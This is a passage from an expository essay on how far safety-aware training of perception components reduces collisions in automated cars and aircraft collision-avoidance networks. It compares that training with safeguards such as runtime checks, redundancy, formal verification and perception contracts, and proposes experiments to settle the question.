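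Reductions of a third to a half are large by the standards of safety engineering, so the results are encouraging about training itself, though much less so about improving a detector in isolation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which tested how the choice of where to run a detector affects braking, points to another limit. It counts a collision as preventable only if the car hits something in front of it and the need to brake arose early enough, which at 12 metres per second means at least 2.4 seconds before contact. Most collisions on its 155 simulated routes did not meet both conditions, so no detector could have prevented them through braking alone.

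### Do better safety scores go with fewer collisions?

Closed-loop tests are slow, so engineers would like a detection score that predicts the results. Liao and colleagues compared several scores with collision rates in a closed-loop simulator. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for their own measure, which also penalises boxes placed too far from the car. Squaring these values suggests that average precision accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and the safety measure for about 86%. This is the best evidence that a safety-aware measure is worth using, but it comes from the measure's inventors. A correlation across different detectors also does not show that training one detector towards a higher score will reduce its collisions.

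Liao and colleagues go on to make roughly that step, estimating that giving automated cars data from roadside sensors would cut collisions at a busy junction from 5.48 a year to 2.67. The estimate assumes a linear relation between detection score and collisions, with a correlation of −0.8. It also treats the chance variation in a yearly count, $\sqrt{5.48}\approx2.34$, as variation caused by differences in detector quality. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. The figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

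Object relevance can also help after training. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, changed which detections reach the planner without changing the detectors. They replaced the single confidence threshold with a high one for ordinary objects and a low one for critical objects. With a base threshold of 0.65 and a factor of 1.3, an ordinary detection needs a confidence above 0.845 and a critical one needs only 0.5.

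They measured the results with PKL, which grows as detection errors change the planned path. The average PKL fell from 78.3 to 40.1 for one laser-based detector, but only from 3.49 to 3.25 for the best detector. They chose the thresholds on the same ten scenes they used for scoring, which favours the new method. PKL also does not distinguish dangerous deviations from harmless ones, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out, so nobody yet knows whether the filter prevents collisions. Their baseline figures may be more informative. The detector with the second-highest average precision had the worst PKL, 19 times that of the detector with the lowest average precision.

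### Where assurance should rest

Some safety engineers conclude that training can improve a component but should count for little in the argument that a system is safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, makes much of this case. It says that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that the rest of the system must allow for its errors. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again. A separate team should verify the component using data that team has specified and collected, because the people who trained the component may have overlooked the same cases it misses.

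*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes a similar, older design in which a learned component handles comfort and strategy, and a non-learned component enforces hard safety constraints.

The networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, satisfy many of the written rules that researchers have checked. Yet Bak and Tran usually needed less than a minute to find a near-collision once they followed both aircraft over time. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The second fault probably comes from how the system encodes angles, so a better loss for single advisories would not obviously fix it.

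Such cases would have been hard to find by simulation. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters with a changing height difference and found about one near-collision in 21 million runs.

Advocates of safety-shaped training reply that verification can't replace it, because verifiers rarely succeed on networks that weren't trained for the property being verified, as De Palma's comparison of attack-trained and certified networks showed. The National Academies partly agree. They say formal methods don't scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing, and they recommend cost-sensitive learning for scenarios where errors do more harm.

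The reply is strong for image networks and weaker for small controllers. Bak and Tran's method rounds aircraft positions, speeds and headings to a grid and runs the network at each grid point, so the network's training does not matter. They used it to prove a rounded version of ACAS Xu safe whenever the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The method works because the network has only a handful of inputs, whereas a camera image has far too many.

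Runtime checks can also depend on learned components. A car allowed to drive only in clear weather has to recognise fog, and it may use a learned component to do so. The National Academies warn that this detector's errors could threaten safety, and that a detector of unfamiliar objects can overlook any feature that never varied in its training data. SMIRK's anomaly detector, a runtime check, caused most of the system's missed pedestrians.

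Redundancy has a similar limit. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, they both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the scanner also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the camera misses, they both miss one in 1,000.

Some safeguards are usable only if the component is well trained. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a perception contract, which specifies what the true situation could be for each output of the perception component. The controller then acts on the riskiest possibility. If the component estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away and the contract allows an error of 5 metres, the car behaves as if the obstacle were 25 metres away. The paper proves that the corrected system stays within its safe states, provided that the component satisfies the contract. A badly trained component might need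 an allowance of 20 metres. The car would then treat the same obstacle as if it were 10 metres away, and could brake much earlier than necessary. Someone also has to show that the component satisfies the contract, including in untested conditions.

Each side can accept the other's evidence. The engineers' case is strongest where the requirement itself may be wrong, because training a component to meet a wrong requirement cannot correct the requirement.

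### An experiment that could decide

The dispute is about whether safety training removes errors that safeguards would have caught anyway. Researchers could test this by building four versions of one driving system, with an ordinary or a safety-trained detector, and with or without safeguards (runtime checks and a second sensor). Suppose that, without safeguards, 10,000 dangerous encounters lead to 400 collisions with the ordinary detector and 250 with the safety-trained one, and that safeguards reduce the 400 to 200. If safeguards also reduce the 250 to about 200, training prevents no further collisions once they are in place, and the safety engineers are right about where to spend the effort. If safeguards reduce the 250 to 150 or fewer, training prevents collisions that the safeguards miss.

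A separate team should design the encounters and include conditions missing from the training data. Researchers should train each detector several times, since underspecification can make single runs misleading, and choose the final versions before the test. They should also count unnecessary emergency stops, because a detector that triggers braking for everything would otherwise score best.

A test needs about 10,800 independent encounters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between collision rates of 2% and 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. NeuroNCAP's 20 combinations offer far too little variety for this, but a simulator that can generate new scenes could produce enough encounters. None of the five studies compared training with safeguards in this way.

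A smaller experiment could test the advocates' reply about verification. Researchers could train one set of ACAS Xu networks to keep the aircraft apart over a whole encounter and another set only to copy the table, then apply Bak and Tran's method to both. If the method proved the system safe over a much wider range of speeds with the first set than with the second, the first kind of training would have made the system itself easier to assure.
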